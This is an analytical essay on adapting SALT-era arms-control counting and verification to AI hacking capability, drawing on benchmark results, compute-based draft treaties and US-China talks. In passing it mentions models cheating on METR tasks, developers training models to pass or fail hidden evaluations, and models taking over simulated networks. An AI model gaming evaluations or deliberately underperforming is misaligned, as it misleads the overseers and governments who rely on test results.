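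The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second harness, well above its best score with the first. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Readers can easily compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only the older model had used the standard harness. That comparison makes the new model look about thirteen times as good, but the ratio is about eight when both use the standard harness. A company advertising a model wants the higher score, but under a treaty its government would want the lower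 one.

Test results also depend on how much computing a model can use. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the limit on The Last Ones. It keeps the limit low so that it can compare old and new models, and accepts that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

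The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, rates complete systems in its "Cyber Weapon Index". Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model alone "materially understates the risk", because an attacker will add a harness and tools and let the system act independently. Negotiators who accepted that view would have to count combinations of model and harness, which would be difficult because a programmer can write a new harness in an afternoon.

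### A SALT II rule for models

SALT II counted a whole type of missile as MIRVed after a single test with MIRVs. A similar rule for AI might read:

> Every version of a model counts at the best result any version has reached on the agreed test, using any agreed harness.

The results on The Last Ones show how the rule would work:

| Model | Own result | Counts as, end of April | Counts as, after the May results |
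|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not yet tested | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The rule only sorts models into classes, so an agreement would still have to limit something within each class, as SALT II limited launchers. An AI agreement could limit the number of running copies. Suppose each country may run 1,000 copies of models that count as finishing at least half their attempts, and a company in one country runs 1,500 copies of the first Mythos Preview. None of them count in April, but the May result makes all 1,500 count, which puts the country 500 over the limit although nothing on the company's computers has changed.

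The agreement would also have to define what counts as a version of a model. Negotiators could not apply SALT II's five percent test, because a model has no length or weight. Names would be a poor guide, since developers choose them. Under one possible definition, models would be versions of each other if a developer made them by further training the same original model.

A lot would depend on that definition. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were separate models, the older one would count as zero on Zero Energy. If they were versions of one model, the older one would count as 12 of 12, the score of GPT-6.2 Astra. A company would therefore want its improved model to pass as new, so that copies of the old one kept their lower score, whereas under SALT II a government wanted its improved missile to pass as an old type, because the treaty restricted new ones.

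Supporters of the rule could argue that it removes the need to know which version is running. A company can switch versions by changing a file, and outsiders wouldn't see the change. SALT II's count of every silo at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk had the same advantage. If the later Mythos Preview is available, each computer running the first version could be switched to it, so the higher count is a reasonable estimate of what the operator could do next week.

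The rule is also simple, because governments would not need to agree how many copies of a weak model equal one copy of a strong one. The tank negotiators avoided a similar argument by counting every tank as one. The rule takes a model's best result under any agreed harness, so GPT-6 Astra would count at 99.9 percent on the puzzle games whatever harness its users preferred. Using the highest known result is prudent when testers expect their figures to be too low, as AISI did when it called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling".

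The rule's caution has limits. Once a model succeeds in every run, a stronger model cannot score higher. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for less than half the cost of GPT-6 Astra, but the rule would count them the same. The rule would also give GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of over 270 hours if applied to METR's results with cheating counted as success, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

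A more serious objection is that the rule penalizes developers for testing. A new test can raise a model's count but never lower it, even if the higher score is due to luck. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in six or more of ten runs. Over ten such sets of runs, the chance of this happening at least once is about 38 percent. A developer who tests often would therefore end up with a higher count than one who tests the same model once, and a developer who never tests would have no result to count.

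SALT II had much less trouble with untested weapons, because no government would rely on a missile it had not flown, and the other side could watch the flights. A company can sell a model without testing its hacking ability, and outsiders cannot observe a test inside a data centre. Negotiators could reduce the problem by giving every untested large model the highest class that any model has reached. START's 40 percent rule did something similar for new missiles. Developers would then have a reason to test, but also a reason to use a weak harness and a small budget so that their models score low. The agreement would have to specify the harness, the budget and the number of attempts.

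The rule would also restrict defensive work. AISI describes a two-week project in which its staff used several leading models to look for flaws in a copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. The rule would count copies of a model used for such work the same as copies used for attacks, and a model that was better at finding flaws would reach the ceiling sooner.

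The CFE Treaty could leave out antitank weapons as mainly defensive, but an AI model that finds a flaw can help its user either repair the flaw or exploit it. Governments could exempt copies assigned to defence, but an operator could use one to attack by giving it different instructions.

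## Could such a count be verified and kept up to date?

Inspectors could verify the number of AI chips more easily than the number of models or their test scores, so many proposals for AI agreements start with chips, even though chip counts are a poor measure of hacking ability.

### The case for inspecting hardware

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that inspecting AI would plausibly resemble inspecting nuclear weapons. In both cases, governments have to check nationwide inventories of items that also have peaceful uses, restrict companies as well as state bodies, protect secrets and catch well-funded cheats. Baker expects governments to accept only less burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they treat AI security as a lower priority, but thinks this could change as the risks grow.

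Inspectors could record most new AI chips as they leave a small number of factories, though China is developing its own supply chain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print those processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips use. Taiwan would not need to sign the agreement to admit inspectors, since it already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

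Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with the power of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

### A draft agreement with numbers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They wrote their draft treaty for that purpose, not to limit hacking, but it shows in detail how a limit based on computing might work. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs:

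| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, over 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The authors would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they use computing as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

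Any group of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The memory test closes a gap like the one Nvidia found in the American export rules. If the limit covered only computing power, an owner could keep 106 of Nvidia's H20 chips outside declared facilities. The memory test lowers that to 13, because each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and 16 H100s have 1,280. The draft also counts a calculation on low-precision numbers as a full operation, so a developer cannot lower its total by using them.

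Each country would have 120 days to register its chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could install cameras, measure a facility's power use and repeat some of its declared jobs to see whether the results match. If an operator had falsified 1 percent of its records, inspectors who repeated 300 randomly chosen jobs would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Repeating declared jobs would not reveal chips that the operator never declared.

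Undeclared chips could break the limit quickly. By the authors' figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden site with 1,000 would need about 12 days. The same site would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described as above the frontier at the time. Hardware inspection could therefore miss small breaches but would probably catch the largest training runs, which is close to what American officials meant by "adequate" verification in SALT II.

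Researchers disagree about where to set the limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four focus on verification methods and do not specify a limit. The other four would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests using compute mainly as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination, because better data and designs can improve a model without more compute.

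### What the draft would miss about hacking

The draft would reveal some changes in a country's AI cyber capability and miss others:

| Change | Would inspectors notice? |
|---|---|
| Training a large new model | Probably |
| Further training of an existing model | Probably, above 10²² FLOP |
| Running more copies of an existing model | Perhaps, if declared chips become busier |
| Giving a model a better harness | No |
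| Switching copies from defence to attack | Probably not |
| Running a published model on a few chips | No |

The draft covers only methods that change a model's weights, so its rules would not apply to a better harness. The limit of 16 H100s makes large training runs impractically slow but leaves ample capacity to run a finished model. The chips' combined memory could hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. An intelligence agency could therefore put a strong published model on an undeclared cluster and use it to break into computer systems.

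Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking what a finished model is doing is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. They wrote in 2025 that governments should stop training before dangerous models exist, since afterwards they would have to control use as well. It is already too late to do this for hacking, because GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-protected simulated network. The draft would let its owner keep running it.

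### Inspection and secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is rare because proof of compliance can also expose weaknesses to a rival. Two sides can agree only if some level of access is enough to reassure one and safe enough for the other. SALT I met this condition because satellites could already photograph the silos, so a treaty that counted them revealed little more.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computing. To confirm that a run stayed below that amount, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work itself. The inspector could then learn how fast the other country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work.

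Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A government that fears spying will release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can point to that doubt and demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. Better software for analysing the data does not solve this, because it helps an inspector find secrets as well as violations. A government also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored records using the AI systems available in ten years.

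Similarly, in talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspection.

One reply from supporters of inspection is that inspectors could check something narrow. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors counted covered warheads without seeing their design. Similarly, an AI data centre could connect its chips with cables that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train a large one with the methods of 2025. An inspector could then check the cables without seeing what the chips were computing. DeepSeek's success with the slower links on the H800 chip suggests that engineers would look for ways around this limit, so the cables would have to be much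 slower than those links.

Daley proposes a stricter standard called "filterability". The system that collects the evidence should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to see what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Daley also wants experts from both countries to test monitoring systems together before negotiators settle their positions. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley says these steps would slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

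Another reply is to ask for less, as in Daley's example, where both countries may keep training larger models as long as they declare them. Each then gets warning of the other's progress, which serves the aim of predictability, as the SALT ceilings did. This would not appeal to a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first, and even a willing country would need the warning early. If inspectors discover a training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they can no longer prevent it.

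The objection is much stronger against counting test scores than against counting chips. To verify a score, a foreign tester would have to run a rival's best model with its safeguards off, and would learn how well it attacks. The tester would also have to hide the test from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to pass or fail it. The result would also be open to dispute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that existing treaty checks depend on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently. Researchers have no comparable way to show what an AI system might do, and their methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts.

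### Hardware with both civilian and military uses

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, look at how easily an outsider can distinguish a weapon from civilian equipment, and how closely the two are connected in industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system.

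Daley places AI data centres between these two cases. They are as visible as silos, but the same building may serve a chatbot company, a university and an intelligence agency.

Negotiators could respond by counting all chips whatever their use, as the CFE Treaty counted tanks whichever force held them. That would settle what counts, but a cap on chips would also restrict medicine, science and ordinary business, whereas a cap on silos barely affected civilians. Scher and colleagues try to limit these effects by allowing chips to stay in use under supervision, with exemptions for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

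They also allow lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites, including those of armies and intelligence agencies. This makes the agreement easier for governments to accept, and it may be reasonable for a limit on training, since automated monitoring could still detect a very large run. It is a serious gap for a limit on hacking, because armies and intelligence agencies are most likely to carry out a state's cyberattacks.

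### How fast a limit would go out of date

AISI tracks AI cyber capability with a time horizon like METR's, but for hacking tasks. It first estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and later every 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded both trends.

SALT I's Interim Agreement had a term of five years. If either rate continued for that long, the results would be:

| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth | A one-hour task becomes |
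|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 7.5 | about 180-fold | about a month of full-time work |
| 4.7 months | 12.8 | about 7,000-fold | more than three years of full-time work |

These figures are only illustrative. AISI has a short history of results, and no expert has spent three years on one of its test tasks. Progress could also slow down, or continue faster than either rate, and a task that takes a hundred times as long is not necessarily a hundred times as dangerous. But the slower rate is still far faster than anything the nuclear treaties dealt with. Even the number of warheads on American submarine missiles, which the launcher count missed, rose only about eightfold in eight years.

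A limit on training would also weaken over time, because developers keep learning to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from the start would produce a model that would originally have needed 243 times as much. After a little over four years, a developer could use 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval under the draft, to train a model that would once have taken 10²⁴.

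Progress may also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The treaty could lower its limits on a fixed schedule, as SALT II did with its overall ceiling. If the threefold rate held, the limit after *t* years would be:

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

A schedule would need no new negotiation each year, but it could not account for a jump. The number of chips an owner could keep unsupervised would also have to shrink, until inspectors had to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would instead prohibit research into better training methods, a ban they regret but think necessary.

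Verifying that ban would be much harder than counting chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and suggest that governments rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But a researcher can have an idea without buying any equipment, and the ban would not stop anyone from improving a harness.

### How quickly treaty commissions worked

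Earlier treaties had standing bodies to deal with unforeseen problems. SALT I's Standing Consultative Commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, mostly in private. START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission could also change technical details without a formal amendment, if the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. The CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group met in Vienna, settled questions of interpretation and updated the list of weapon models. All three bodies needed consensus, so any member could block a decision.

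The table shows how long governments took to settle some disputes under these treaties, and how much AISI's measure would grow in the same time at each of its two rates:

| Issue | Time to settle | Growth at 8 months | Growth at 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures for dismantling old launchers after SALT I | 26 months (1972–74) | 10-fold | 46-fold |
| New Soviet silos that turned out to be control centres | about 4 years (1973–77) | 64-fold | 1,200-fold |
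| Soviet army units reassigned to the navy | 7 months (1990–91) | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Russian request to change the CFE flank limits | 32 months (1993–96) | 16-fold | 110-fold |

The quickest settlement came when the United States and its allies refused to ratify the CFE Treaty until the dispute was resolved, and foreign ministers did much of the bargaining. Some disputes lasted much longer than any in the table. In 2005, more than ten years after START took effect, the State Department reported that a number of long-standing complaints in the treaty's commission were still unresolved.

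The commissions were slow partly because delay did little harm. A missile takes years to build, and old launchers do not become more dangerous while diplomats argue about how to dismantle them. The commissions also mostly clarified definitions and procedures, and left the main limits alone. An AI agreement would need frequent changes to its main numerical limit. Under START, such a change would have required an amendment, and in the United States amendments normally go to the Senate.

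Scher and colleagues propose a faster procedure, in which the head of the agreement's technical body could change the computing limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. AISI's measure grows by only about 9 or 16 percent in thirty days, depending on which of its two rates is used, so the procedure would be fast enough. But the two governments would have to agree each time, and one would usually lose more than the other from a lower limit. They would have to settle such a bargain several times a year, whereas the 1972 negotiators had to do so once for five years.

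Limits based on tests would need the same upkeep. AISI spent five months working on Zero Energy, longer than its shorter estimate of the doubling time. A commission would always need a new test in preparation, and both governments would have to accept each test before they knew how their own models would score.

### What a limit on two countries would leave out

AISI also found that the best models with published weights were four to seven months behind the best models of any kind on hacking tasks. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, that lag means the leading models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

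Suppose the United States and China agree in January to limit copies of any model as capable as that month's best. If the lag stays the same, an equally capable model would become available for anyone to download sometime between May and August. The two countries would be limiting their own use of a capability that other governments and criminal groups could use freely. SALT did not have this problem, because in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the world's long-range missiles and nobody else could copy an SS-18.

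The two governments could prohibit their companies from publishing such models. This might achieve a lot, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot produce some of the strongest published models. Developers elsewhere would also find it harder to catch up if they could no longer train on the leading systems' answers. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that governments cannot stop people from using the published ones, and aim only to prevent large amounts of further training.

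The lag still helps defenders because, for four to seven months, companies with access to the best models can look for flaws that most attackers cannot yet find as easily. A limit on publishing would give these companies more time, even if it did nothing to restrain the two governments.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to discuss AI risks, but neither has publicly proposed a limit on cyber capability. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese announcement refers only to artificial intelligence, Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

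United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) ("China-US AI dialogue to begin") reports that the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September, and that the next was due on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published results from it.

Testing is the most relevant item on the agenda. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That could become a small version of the joint technical work that Daley recommends. Neither country would have to reveal a model's score, and the incident channel requires no count.

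AISI, METR and Irregular test OpenAI's systems by arrangement with the company. An agreement between rivals would need testers whom both governments trusted and whose access no company could withdraw. Neither government has announced that it will let the other's experts test its companies' unreleased models.

Bessent told CNBC the day after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement is a promise about conduct, so an inspector would have nothing to count, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*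 reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said "we have to watch it", but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected. An agreement based on chips would require the two governments to share information about hardware that the US is trying to keep from China.

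The two presidents are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
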